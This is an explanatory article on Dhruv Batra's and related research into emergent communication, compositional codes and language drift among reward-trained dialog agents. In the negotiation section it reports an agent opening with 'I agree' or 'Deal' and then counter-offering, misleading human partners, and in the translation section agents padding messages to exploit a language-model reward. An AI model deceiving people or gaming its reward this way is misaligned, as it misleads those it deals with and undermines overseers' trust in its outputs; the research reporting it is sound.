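# Dhruv Batra's research on emergent communication and language drift between AI agents

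## The research question and the game behind it

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop, without being taught a language, because it helps them earn a reward. Researchers study it by giving two or more agents a task that none can finish alone, opening a channel between them, and examining the messages they send. In 2017 the computer scientist Dhruv Batra and several co-authors published experiments of this kind on conversational agents. Some agents started with meaningless symbols, while others first learned English from human conversations and then trained for reward. The second approach can lead to language drift, in which agents that begin with a human language move away from its normal grammar or meanings as they train for reward.

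Batra was then at Georgia Tech and Facebook AI Research. Satwik Kottur and José Moura worked at Carnegie Mellon, Stefan Lee worked at Virginia Tech, and Abhishek Das was Batra's doctoral student. Devi Parikh, who also ran a laboratory at Georgia Tech, co-authored Visual Dialog, the collection of human conversations about photographs that the English-speaking agents trained on. Mike Lewis of Facebook AI Research led a parallel project on agents that negotiate, with Parikh and Batra among his co-authors. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*, describes how Parikh, Das and Batra, who still work together, left Meta to build Yutori, a start-up whose agents operate web browsers for users. AI Engineer's *Dhruv Batra*, a 2026 conference profile, lists him as co-founder and chief scientist.

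The work began as a criticism of supervised training, the usual way to train dialog systems, in which a model learns to reproduce dialogs written by people. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model trained this way never steers a conversation, so it never deals with the consequences of its own answers. The model reads a human conversation up to some point and produces the next reply. The trainer scores that reply against the human one and then discards it, and the next round continues from what the human wrote. They proposed letting two agents talk to each other and rewarding both when the talk achieved something. This leaves open what language the agents use. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked under what conditions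 such a game produces a language that people can interpret.

### Lewis's signalling game

The game descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to explain how words could have conventional meanings when nobody could have met to agree on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell mocking the idea of such a meeting, with "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" voting to call a cow a cow.

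In the smallest case, a hidden object is either red or blue, with equal probability. The sender sees it and transmits one of two signals, X or Y. The receiver sees only the signal and guesses the colour. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each player follows one of four fixed rules. The average payoffs are as follows.

| Sender's rule | Receiver: X means red, Y means blue | Receiver: X means blue, Y means red | Receiver: always guess red | Receiver: always guess blue |
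|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red → X, blue → Y | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Red → Y, blue → X | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always X | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always Y | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of rules earn the full payoff, and they differ only in which signal goes with which colour. Once the players have settled on either pair, a player who switches alone earns less. Lewis called such a pair of rules a signalling system. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, observes that any reshuffling of the signals yields an equally good system, and concludes that their meaning is "purely conventional". Driving on the right is conventional in the same way, since the left would work equally well if everyone kept to it.

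With *n* states and *n* signals, there are *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) equally good systems, which makes 6 for three states and roughly 10<sup>89</sup> for the 64 objects in the Georgia Tech group's toy world. If one of these systems used English words in their English senses, agents would get the same reward for using it as for using any other, because reward depends only on whether the guess fits the object. Something else, such as human examples or limits on the channel, has to steer the agents toward a human language.

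Reward does not guarantee a perfect code. Skyrms studies populations in which successful rules spread at the expense of unsuccessful ones, which he notes is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. With three states, or with one of two states much more likely than the other, some populations get stuck in "pooling", where the sender uses one signal for several states and the receiver responds as well as it can.

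### What Q-bot and A-bot add

Das and colleagues changed Lewis's game so that the receiver asks questions instead of waiting for a signal. The receiver, Q-bot, asks about an object or image it cannot see, and the sender, A-bot, can see it and answers. They talk for several rounds, so Q-bot can base a question on the previous answer. In the version with photographs, Q-bot starts with a one-sentence caption and tries to pick the right picture from a set.

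The toy version, which Kottur and colleagues named Task & Talk, shows more plainly why questions matter. A-bot sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, such as a green dotted square. Q-bot has a task that A-bot does not know, such as "find the colour and the style". They exchange single symbols for two rounds, with Q-bot going first, and then Q-bot guesses the two attributes. Each agent therefore knows something the other does not. If A-bot knew the task, it could send the two answers unprompted, and the game would reduce to Lewis's. The designers hoped that withholding information from both agents would give meaning to the questions as well as the answers. Unlike in Lewis's game, the meaning of an answer can also depend on the question, so "2" may stand for green after one question and for square after another.

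Neural networks compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and could pass these to each other directly. Das and colleagues give two reasons for making them exchange symbols instead. The first is that if the agents use English words, people can read the logs and take part themselves, either by questioning A-bot about a photograph or by answering for it while Q-bot guesses. The second is to prevent cheating. Q-bot's guess is a vector, the summary of the photograph that a standard image-recognition network computes. If A-bot could send vectors, it could ignore every question and send that summary, and Q-bot would score perfectly without any dialog. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, reject real-valued messages on similar grounds, because a sender can pack far more information into them than into discrete ones.

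The readability argument holds only if the symbols are already words, because a log full of X, Y and 2 is easy to inspect but may be impossible to understand. The argument about cheating is also limited, because a big enough vocabulary lets A-bot give every object its own symbol, as the toy experiments later showed.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions that lead to reward more likely and other actions less likely. For these agents, an action is an utterance or a guess. Each agent has a policy, π, which assigns a probability to every symbol it could produce, given what it has seen and heard so far. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to raise the expected reward, *J*.

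For their toy world Das and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and does not scale to large problems. For the agents that discuss photographs they turned to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and Kottur and colleagues used REINFORCE in the toy world as well. Under this method the agents play a game, the trainer notes the reward, and then nudges each policy so that the symbols just used become more probable if the reward was positive and less probable if it was negative. For Q-bot the rule is

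$$\nabla_{\theta_Q} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \; \nabla_{\theta_Q} \log \pi_Q(q_t \mid s_t^Q) \,\right]$$

where *q<sub>t</sub>* is the symbol that Q-bot produced in round *t*, *s<sub>t</sub><sup>Q</sup>* is everything it knew at that moment, and *R* is the reward. The gradient of the logarithm gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make *q<sub>t</sub>* likelier; *R* sets how far to move, and whether forwards or backwards. The 𝔼 stands for an average, which in practice the trainer estimates from a sample of games. A-bot's rule is the same with its own symbols and parameters.

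Suppose Q-bot gives X and Y a probability of one half each, produces X, and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable score per symbol and a step size of 1, a single update raises the probability of X to about 73 per cent. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 27 per cent. If Q-bot had happened to produce Y in that first rewarded game, the probability of Y would have risen by the same amount. The update formula doesn't refer to English, and early accidents like this help decide which of the many equally good codes a pair ends up with.

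Each agent also learns while its partner is changing. Kottur and colleagues treat the partner as part of an unpredictable environment, so neither agent can inspect the other to see what a symbol is supposed to mean. Each has only the symbols and the score to learn from.

### What a readable language would need

Reading such a code requires grounding, a stable link between a symbol and something in the world. The symbol X is grounded if an agent always uses it to ask about colour, but not if the agent uses it to ask about colour in one game and shape in the next.

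A language is compositional when parts of a message carry separate meanings that can be recombined to describe new things. Someone who knows the words "green", "red" and "square" and has seen a green square can understand "red square" without having seen one. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) contrasts this with a holistic language, which has a separate word for every possible meaning.

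The game itself does little to favour compositional codes. Suppose the objects come in four colours and four shapes, and each message is two symbols drawn from a set of four. The 16 possible objects can be paired unambiguously with the 16 possible messages in 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways. All of these codes earn full marks on those 16 objects, but only 1,152 are compositional in the sense that one position always gives the colour and the other always gives the shape. These counts don't predict which code agents will learn, because a training method may favour some codes over others. But *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) cites work by Ren and colleagues which found that agents converge more easily on a holistic protocol than on a fully compositional one (a protocol is the shared rule for turning knowledge into symbols and back).

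Language drift concerns agents that start with a readable language. An agent that used "red" for red things might, after enough training for reward, start using it for blue ones, and its partner might adopt the new meaning. Havrylov and Titov raised this swap in 2017, without using the term "drift", as a risk of rewarding messages only for looking statistically like English, because the words can change meaning while the messages still look like English.

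### What researchers reported in 2016 and 2017

Against this background the results of those two years looked encouraging, because several groups reported that something like a sensible language did appear.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed two agents a pair of photographs and let the sender, which knew the target, send one symbol to the other agent. The agents had near-perfect success, and their symbols partly followed human categories such as animals and vehicles. In the best case, 46 per cent of objects belonged to the most common category for their symbol, 27 points above chance. The researchers called their evidence tentative. In a further test, people who saw the sender's word picked the right photograph 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But that sender had spent half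 its training learning human labels for images, so this result is weak evidence of what emerges unaided.

Mordatch and Abbeel made the bolder claim that their agents formed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and other agents without any exposure to human language. The agents moved around a simulated two-dimensional space and had to get one another to go to, or look at, coloured landmarks. They combined their symbols into sequences that the researchers transcribed as "GOTO, GREEN". The researchers added the English labels for readability, but the symbols did have separate roles. Mordatch and Abbeel acknowledged that these roles arose partly from a penalty on large vocabularies and partly from training on many different tasks at once.

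Havrylov and Titov let the sender use strings of symbols to single out one photograph among 128, and reported "a degree of compositionality". In the messages they inspected, symbol 5747 in first place went with pictures of animals, and further symbols narrowed this down, in one case to a type of bear. In third place the same symbol matched no category they could name. They acknowledged that natural language is compositional in a different way. The agents succeeded in 95.65 per cent of games using their invented code, while a receiver trained on human captions succeeded in 52.51 per cent. The comparison was hardly fair to English, because people had not written those captions to tell similar pictures apart, but rewarding success on this task would have pulled the agents away from the captions.

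Batra's own group was among the optimists. In March 2017 Das and colleagues reported that their two bots, trained in a toy world of shapes, colours and styles, had come to use X to ask about colour and a fixed set of symbols to answer. They presented this as the automatic emergence of grounded language "with no human supervision!" They also said they had run pilot experiments to choose the vocabulary size and found the choice crucial. Three months later Kottur, Moura, Lee and Batra started from that game and varied the restrictions one after another to find out how much the language depended on those restrictions.

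## Training agents to invent a language, and testing whether it can be read

Das and colleagues ran their March 2017 experiment as a "sanity check" before moving on to photographs. To test whether two agents could work out a code from nothing, they removed the need for vision by giving A-bot each object as a list of three values, such as purple, filled and square. Four colours, four styles and four shapes make 64 objects. Q-bot received one of six tasks, each an ordered pair of attributes to guess. If the task is (shape, colour), the right guess for the purple, filled square is (square, purple), not (purple, square).

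In pilot runs with 64 or more symbols, A-bot ignored the questions and used one symbol for each whole object. The experimenters therefore limited Q-bot to the symbols X, Y and Z and A-bot to 1, 2, 3 and 4, with one symbol per turn. Two answers then allowed only 16 combinations, too few to name 64 objects, so A-bot's answers had to depend on the questions. Each training round of 10,000 dialogs updated one agent's table of expected rewards while the other's stayed fixed. The reward was +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one.

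The pair soon played perfectly. Q-bot used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. When Q-bot said X, A-bot answered 1 for purple, 2 for green, 3 for blue and 4 for red. Das and colleagues presented this as grounded language emerging by itself, and the mapping is as clean as they describe, but they had chosen the vocabulary to exclude the codebook seen in the pilots. Kottur and colleagues later pointed out that Q-bot also lost access to its task before guessing, so the dialog had to show which attributes the task was about. The first experiment also did not test the agents on objects they had not seen in training.

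### Three sets of rules for Task & Talk

Kottur and colleagues kept the 64 objects, six tasks and two rounds fixed, and varied the vocabularies and A-bot's memory. Their agents were neural networks trained with REINFORCE on batches of 1,000 dialogs. Both agents received a reward of +1 if Q-bot got both attributes right and −10 otherwise. The researchers chose these values because training converged faster with them. They trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and held out the rest, which combined familiar values in new ways. For example, the agents might have seen red objects, filled objects and squares during training, but never a red filled square.

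| Symbols for Q-bot and A-bot | A-bot's memory | Possible pairs of answers | Code the agents found | Held-out objects: both attributes right | Held-out objects: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Kept | 4,096 | Codebook | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 and 12 | Kept | 144 | Set partitioning | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 and 4 | Removed | 16 | Compositional | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Accuracy on the training objects was 100 per cent under all three sets of rules, so nobody could have used the reward to tell the codes apart. A Q-bot guessing at random among the four values of each requested attribute would get both right about 6 per cent of the time and at least one right about 44 per cent of the time. On the held-out objects, the share of individual attributes that Q-bot got right (the average of the two held-out columns) rises from 53 to 63 to 85 per cent across the three sets of rules.

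With 64 symbols, A-bot had 4,096 possible pairs of answers for 64 objects. It mostly ignored Q-bot and gave objects their own pairs, sometimes several for the same object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red filled triangle, and no single symbol in either pair meant red. The agents had no agreed pair for an object held out of training.

In the version with 12 answer symbols, the agents had a symbol available for each colour, style and shape, and a question for each attribute, but they did not develop this more language-like system. Q-bot used its first question to convey the whole task, sending X for style and shape in either order, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, while its second question had no consistent meaning. A-bot then used its two answers together to identify one of 16 pairs of values. Kottur and colleagues call this set partitioning and connect it with earlier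 results in game theory on "cheap talk", in which sending a message does not itself change the players' payoffs. Someone reading the log could not interpret either answer separately, and the same symbols meant different things under different tasks.

In the last version, the experimenters cut A-bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so it had no record of whether it was answering the first question or the second. This time the agents developed a compositional code.

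### What the restrictions rule out

A small vocabulary alone would probably not have been enough. If A-bot has four symbols, keeps its memory and knows from the first question which two attributes Q-bot wants, the situation is the same as in the earlier example of 16 objects and 16 messages. Only 1,152 of the 21 trillion perfect codes devote each answer to one attribute, because there are two ways to assign the attributes to the answers and 4! × 4! ways to label their values.

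Removing memory rules out far more. If A-bot always gives the same answer to the same question about the same object, and the task determines which two questions Q-bot asks, then every task needs two different questions, because repeating one would add nothing. When the task is colour and shape, the 16 pairs of answers must match the 16 pairs of values one to one, so neither answer can vary with style. Likewise, when the task is shape and style, neither answer can vary with colour.

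The colour-and-shape task and the shape-and-style task can't share the same pair of questions, because the answers could then vary only with shape. Three symbols make only three pairs (X and Y, Y and Z, X and Z), so each combination of attributes gets its own pair and each symbol belongs to two pairs. Q-bot must therefore be using the symbol common to both tasks to ask about shape.

Under these assumptions, agents that score perfectly on all 64 objects must use a compositional code. The experimenters' restrictions therefore seem to account for much of the positive result, although the real agents trained on about 51 objects and had slightly more freedom. Kottur and colleagues acknowledge this and describe coaxing the agents towards a compositional language.

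### Reading a dialog

Suppose A-bot has a red filled square and Q-bot's task is (shape, colour). In the log of the trained agents, Q-bot sends Y to ask for the shape, and A-bot replies 2, which means square. Q-bot then sends X to ask for the colour, and A-bot replies 4, which means red. Q-bot guesses (square, red). If the task had been (colour, shape), Q-bot would still have asked for the shape first and swapped the values when it guessed.

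With the key, a person can follow the log and predict the dialog for an object the agents have never seen. The key has to include the questions, because 1 means triangle after Y and blue after X. Most mistakes on held-out objects seemed to come from A-bot, which gave a wrong value of the right attribute, such as the wrong colour when Q-bot had asked for the colour.

Kottur and colleagues also traced when each meaning appeared. At regular intervals during training, they drew a tree of all 144 dialogs the symbols allow and noted when each branch came to hold only the objects and tasks that belonged there at the end. By about epoch 20 (an epoch is one cycle of training), Q-bot had settled on Y as its opening question for the four tasks that involve shape, and on Z for (colour, style). It settled on X for the remaining task, (style, colour), only at about epoch 170, and training converged immediately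 afterwards. The agents fixed most of their meanings during a span of 25 epochs, in which accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

### How much the test can bear

These experiments used a world of 64 objects that A-bot perceived perfectly, and the test set was very small. The reported percentages fit 20, 30 and 58 fully correct answers out of 78, which would mean 13 held-out objects with six tasks each. If this inference from the rounding is right, the gap between the codebook and set partitioning is ten answers about 13 objects. The increase to 58 is harder to attribute to chance.

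Batra returned to the game two years later with a partly new team. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) put the number of held-out objects at 12, which doesn't fit the percentages. They also criticised the 2017 test on two grounds. First, it didn't report how much results varied between training runs, and they found the variation to be considerable. Second, because it held out objects at random, a partly compositional code could pass. Agents might have one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled", and combine them to describe a red filled triangle they had never seen, without having any word for red.

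In their harder test, they withheld every object with certain pairs of values, such as green and dotted. They repeated each experiment 16 times, with different random starting points and different held-out sets.

### Replacing agents over generations

Cogswell and colleagues took their remedy from research on the evolution of human language. Children learn a language from incomplete examples, so the forms that survive tend to be easy to learn. A language built from reusable parts is easier to learn than a long list of unrelated words. Two agents that train only with each other face no such pressure, because neither ever has to teach a beginner.

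The experimenters therefore trained five Q-bots and five A-bots, pairing them at random. Every 25,000 epochs they replaced one Q-bot and one A-bot with untrained agents, and they stopped after eight generations. Nobody explicitly taught the newcomers the code their partners already used, but they earned reward sooner if they picked it up.

In the best configuration, accuracy on the harder test rose from 13 to 46 per cent, so the agents still got more than half of the new combinations wrong. Agents did better with replacement than without it under every combination of vocabulary and memory. It made little difference whether the experimenters removed the oldest agents, removed mostly the weakest, or chose at random. A-bots from one population also used more similar codes than A-bots that had trained in separate pairs, which is some evidence that newcomers were learning the existing language.

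The study only partly supports the 2017 account of memory. Agents with the smallest vocabularies and no memory again got the best results, but removing memory made no difference when a single pair of agents trained alone. The harder test may partly explain this, because withholding whole pairs of values leaves the agents freer in how they code the rest.

### Whether a language must be compositional to describe new things

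Kottur and colleagues inspected the symbols as well as the scores, but they relied largely on the scores, assuming that agents which can describe new combinations have a compositional language. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in much larger worlds and removed the questions from the task. A sender described an object with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values, and a receiver had to reconstruct the object from the message.

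Once there were enough objects, the agents described unseen combinations almost perfectly. Chaabouni and colleagues warn that failures in small worlds, including the one Kottur and colleagues reported, may only show that agents can succeed by memorising examples when there are few of them. They also found little support for tightly limiting the number of possible messages. In worlds large enough for the agents to generalise, training succeeded only when there were several times as many possible messages as objects (5.9 times on average), and having even more did no harm.

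To find out whether the successful codes were compositional, they scored them in three ways. One score, positional disentanglement, measures whether each place in a message concerns a single attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here *L* is the length of the message and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the symbol in place *j*. *I* measures how much that symbol reveals about an attribute, and *H* measures how much the symbol varies. The symbol reveals most about attribute *a*<sub>1</sub> and second most about *a*<sub>2</sub>. If the first symbol gives the colour exactly and nothing else, its term is 1. If it reveals as much about shape as about colour, its term is 0.

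At least one of the three scores correlated significantly with accuracy on unseen combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. In one typical setting, codes with more than 98 per cent accuracy had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72. One of the more orderly codes used three symbols for two attributes. The third symbol alone identified one attribute 89 per cent of the time, the second identified the other 68 per cent of the time, and the first resolved the remaining ambiguous cases. A person could partly read such a code, but would do much worse with one that scored 0.02.

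Compositional codes did usually generalize. Of those with a positional score above 0.5, 90 per cent reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations. They were also easier to pass on. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze a sender and trained new receivers on its messages, the positional score correlated with learning speed at 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for a different kind of network. This fits what Cogswell and colleagues found about generations of agents. Kharitonov (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, doubts that even this advantage is general, because on some tasks non-compositional languages were at least as easy to learn.

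*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a later thesis, offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that emergent languages, like human ones, often have several ways of expressing the same thing, and that the usual scores wrongly count this variety as a lack of structure. It also found that regularity correlates with generalisation early in training, but that the correlation disappears once a language is regular enough. Chaabouni and colleagues scored only agents that had finished training, so the correlation may have already disappeared by then.

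The dispute matters less than it might seem for Batra and his co-authors, who wanted to know whether people could read the code. Chaabouni and colleagues found codes that worked on new objects but were hard for people to read. Their result undermines the use of held-out accuracy as a test of readability and further supports the claim that a successful code need not be readable.

### Memory, bandwidth and more recent experiments

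In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2019), Resnick, Gupta and colleagues suggested that the restrictions in Task & Talk worked by leaving the agents less room to memorise. Their example has five shapes and five colours. An agent that numbers all 25 combinations needs 25 entries in memory but only 5 bits per message, while one that describes shape and colour separately needs 10 entries and 6 bits. A compositional code saves memory but needs slightly longer messages, so a very narrow channel can hinder it.

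Resnick and colleagues tested this with a million combinations, made from six concepts with ten values each, on messages of 19 to 25 bits. Telling a million things apart takes at least 20 bits, and giving each concept its own 4 bits takes 24. Small networks needed the longer messages, while some larger ones managed with fewer bits by using non-compositional codes. The researchers also expected networks above some size to memorise the training combinations. One run did, with perfect accuracy in training and zero on new combinations, but they found no general upper limit on network size. They trained the sender and receiver as a single network, so the result may not apply directly to agents that learn separately from reward.

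*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) is the most informative recent study of when compositional codes appear. Senders watched simulated videos of a ball on a ramp and described it in two symbols, and a receiver had to judge which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. In ordinary training, 20 per cent of runs produced a compositional code. When Kaszyński trained the senders with three receivers and reset the receivers every 40 epochs, so that the code had to be learnable from scratch, the share rose to 54 per cent of 80 runs. When four senders each saw part of the video, every run produced a compositional code, and a single sender with the same number of symbols did not match this rate.

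With two senders, the compositional codes had only a small advantage on unseen combinations, 79.3 against 75.9 per cent. The method also failed when the agents had to communicate about image categories, because they memorised a code for each one. Task & Talk's colours and shapes are categories too, so it is uncertain whether the method would help there.

Two other papers from 2026 suggest the same thing. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) found that agents rewarded for communicating numbers did so precisely, but for a number outside their training they typically reused the symbol for the highest number they had learned. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations in which every agent both spoke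 and listened, and found that the more widely agents shared a convention, the easier it was to learn. The agents' messages were single symbols, so the experiment could not test whether agents build messages from parts.

Experiments with language models have also limited the channel. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of models negotiate codes under a message budget. Tighter budgets produced more codes with reusable parts, as judged by another language model that split the codes into pieces and looked for rules. The agents already knew human languages before they invented any codes.

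## Rewarding English-speaking agents without losing English

Photographs give agents far more to talk about than the 64 objects of Task & Talk. Das and colleagues thought that inventing from scratch a readable language for describing photographs would be "tremendously difficult" and unnecessary, since English already exists. So they taught both agents English first and then introduced the reward, which risked language drift.

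### Guessing photographs

The agents learned English from the Visual Dialog dataset, VisDial, which then held ten question-answer pairs about each of 68,000 photographs. For 15 epochs, Q-bot learned to reproduce the human questions and A-bot the human answers. Q-bot also learned to predict the photograph's vector from the conversation.

In the reward stage, Q-bot makes a guess, *ŷ<sub>t</sub>*, at the true vector, *y*, after every round *t*. Both agents earn the amount by which the round reduced the squared distance between the two:

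$$r_t = \lVert y-\hat{y}_{t-1}\rVert^2 - \lVert y-\hat{y}_t\rVert^2$$

If this figure falls from 10 to 7, the reward for that round is 3. If the next answer misleads Q-bot and the figure rises to 8, the reward is −1. The rewards for a dialog add up to the overall improvement, which here is 2. Das and colleagues applied REINFORCE to each round separately because the total does not show which exchanges helped. Nobody has to judge the conversation, so the agents can play any number of games.

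Training shifted gradually from imitation to reward. At first the agents imitated people for nine rounds of each dialog and trained for reward only in the tenth. Each epoch then switched one more round to RL, until no imitation was left. Das and colleagues wanted to keep a single bad question or answer from derailing the dialog, and they found this schedule crucial. But once every round used RL, nothing in the training kept the agents speaking English.

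The researchers tested the agents on about 9,500 new photographs and ranked the photographs by closeness to Q-bot's guess. After ten rounds, the true photograph ranked more than 3 percentile points, or roughly 300 places, higher for the reward-trained pair than for the supervised pair. The supervised agents got worse after the second or third round, partly because they got stuck repeating themselves. In one dialog, Q-bot asked four times in a row whether the skiers were wearing goggles. The reward-trained A-bot also gave fewer answers like "I can't tell", which are a safe way to imitate people but don't help Q-bot find the picture.

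To see whether A-bot still answered as people do, Das and colleagues had it rank 100 candidate answers to each VisDial question. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the human answer comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. A-bot scored 0.436 before reward training and 0.428 after. When they froze Q-bot and trained A-bot on both human answers and the reward, it scored 0.437. Freezing Q-bot without the human answers gave 0.428, so the continued supervision seems to account for the small recovery. The test measures only how A-bot ranks sentences that people wrote, not the sentences it produces or any of Q-bot's English.

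A human study was a closer test of whether the agents kept to English. People read a ten-round dialog and picked their five best guesses from 16 photographs. The true image's mean rank improved from 3.70 with the supervised agents to 2.73 with the reward-trained ones, and Das and colleagues concluded that the agents "do not deviate off English". The study shows that the reward-trained agents' dialogs were more useful to people. But a reader can often find the right picture from a few content words, even when the grammar is bad, and the supervised agents' repetitive dialogs were easy to improve on.

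Batra and Stefan Lee later co-wrote a less favourable account of the 2017 experiment. *Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) said that the language "also diverges, becoming difficult for humans to understand". The paper reported no new test of the 2017 agents, so the disagreement between the two accounts remains unresolved.

### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

Q-bot and A-bot always win or lose together, but the agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) have partly conflicting interests. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide them. The items are worth a total of 10 to each player, but neither player knows how the other values them. They chat, and then each separately states the agreed split. If the statements differ, or the players give up, both score zero.

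The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they used reinforcement learning (RL) to train it against a copy of itself. Updating both copies led the agents away from human language, and the press later seized on the researchers' remark about this. The researchers therefore froze one copy, and after every four RL updates to the other they made one supervised update on the human dialogs. Freezing one copy prevents the agents from developing a private code, because both would have to learn it. The supervised updates pull the learning agent back towards what people wrote.

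Lewis and colleagues measured drift mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts human messages. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words at each step. Perplexity on the test dialogs rose from 5.47 to 5.86 with RL, but they point out that the rise may come from different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. On a second measure, in which the model had to pick the actual message out of 2,083 human ones, the RL agent did very slightly better than the supervised one.

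They also tested a planning method that needs no further training. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten replies, simulates the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sends the reply with the highest expected score. The average scores were as follows.

| Agent | Against the supervised agent | Against people, all dialogs | Against people, agreed deals only | Dialogs with people that ended in a deal |
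|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| RL, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues said they were the first to show that dialog agents trained with RL outperform supervised ones in negotiations with people. For RL without planning, their results support this only if failed negotiations are excluded. Over all dialogs, the RL agent averaged 4.3 and the supervised agent 4.7, because more people walked away from the RL agent. A failed negotiation scores zero under the rules the agent was trained on, so the average over all dialogs is the fairer test. On that measure, only the supervised agent with planning beat the supervised agent without it. The RL agent with planning outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but fell just short of the 4.7 scored by the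 supervised agent without planning.

The frozen partner helps explain the gap between the first two columns. The RL agents learned to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which works on a partner that gives in easily, but people often preferred no deal to giving in. Freezing the partner may have protected the English, but it also made the agents practise against a poor model of a person.

The RL agent with planning sometimes wrote fluent but misleading messages, opening with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. This frustrated the people it was negotiating with. The researchers suggest that it had learned from the human dialogs that such messages usually come at the end and are seldom followed by further bargaining.

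### Other ways to hold the language in place

Human dialogs for the task are expensive to collect, and a frozen partner cannot adapt, so researchers looked for other ways to keep the agents speaking English. A translation game let them compare the results precisely.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which one agent translates a French caption into English and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second gives to the correct German sentence. Since every caption also has an English version written by a person, the researchers could measure drift with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. Training with this reward alone raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 but cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38.

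In one run, the agents came to use "punk" for "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the human version had "child", and the second agent could translate it into the correct German word. Havrylov and Titov had worried about this kind of swap in 2017.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues tried a different remedy on the same game. Cogswell and colleagues returned to the photograph-guessing task.

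| Remedy | What stays fixed | What it costs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two outside models that score each message, one for plausible English and one for fit with a picture | A picture for every caption, suitable English text, and a cap on message length | English BLEU of up to 26.24, against 12.38 with reward alone |
| Lu and colleagues | Nothing permanently; the agent repeatedly imitates a reward-trained copy of itself for a limited time | Repeated copying and imitation for as long as reward training lasts | German BLEU up by 12.6 points, with English at its starting level |
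| Cogswell and colleagues | The part of Q-bot that puts a planned question into words | Lower accuracy than a conventional Q-bot in one of six settings | 69% correct guesses with people answering, against 45% for the conventional Q-bot |

The full reward in Lee and colleagues' method has three terms, where *m* is the English message and the two β values are weights:

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{image}\mid m)$$

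The first term rewards a good German translation, the second uses a language model to reward plausible English, and the third rewards a message that fits the picture. With the language model term but not the picture term, the English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training text. But the language model isn't given the French caption, so a fluent sentence about something else can still earn a high reward. The agents also padded their messages with quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text and rare in captions. The picture term alone barely helped, with a score of 14.20, because it does little for grammar.

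Keeping their English did not make the agents less successful at the task. The version with the best English score reached 27.86 in German, well above the version trained on reward alone. Freezing the first agent kept its English intact but gave a German score of only 22.37.

Lu and colleagues wanted a method that needed no pictures or outside models. They start with an English-speaking "student", copy it to make a "teacher", and train the teacher briefly for reward. The teacher then translates a set of sentences, the student learns to imitate the translations for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats. The method relies on regular patterns being easier to learn than exceptions, as Batra's group did when it replaced agents over generations, but uses this to preserve the structure of English instead of creating a new one. After most imitation phases, a separate language model rated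 the student's English as more probable than the teacher's.

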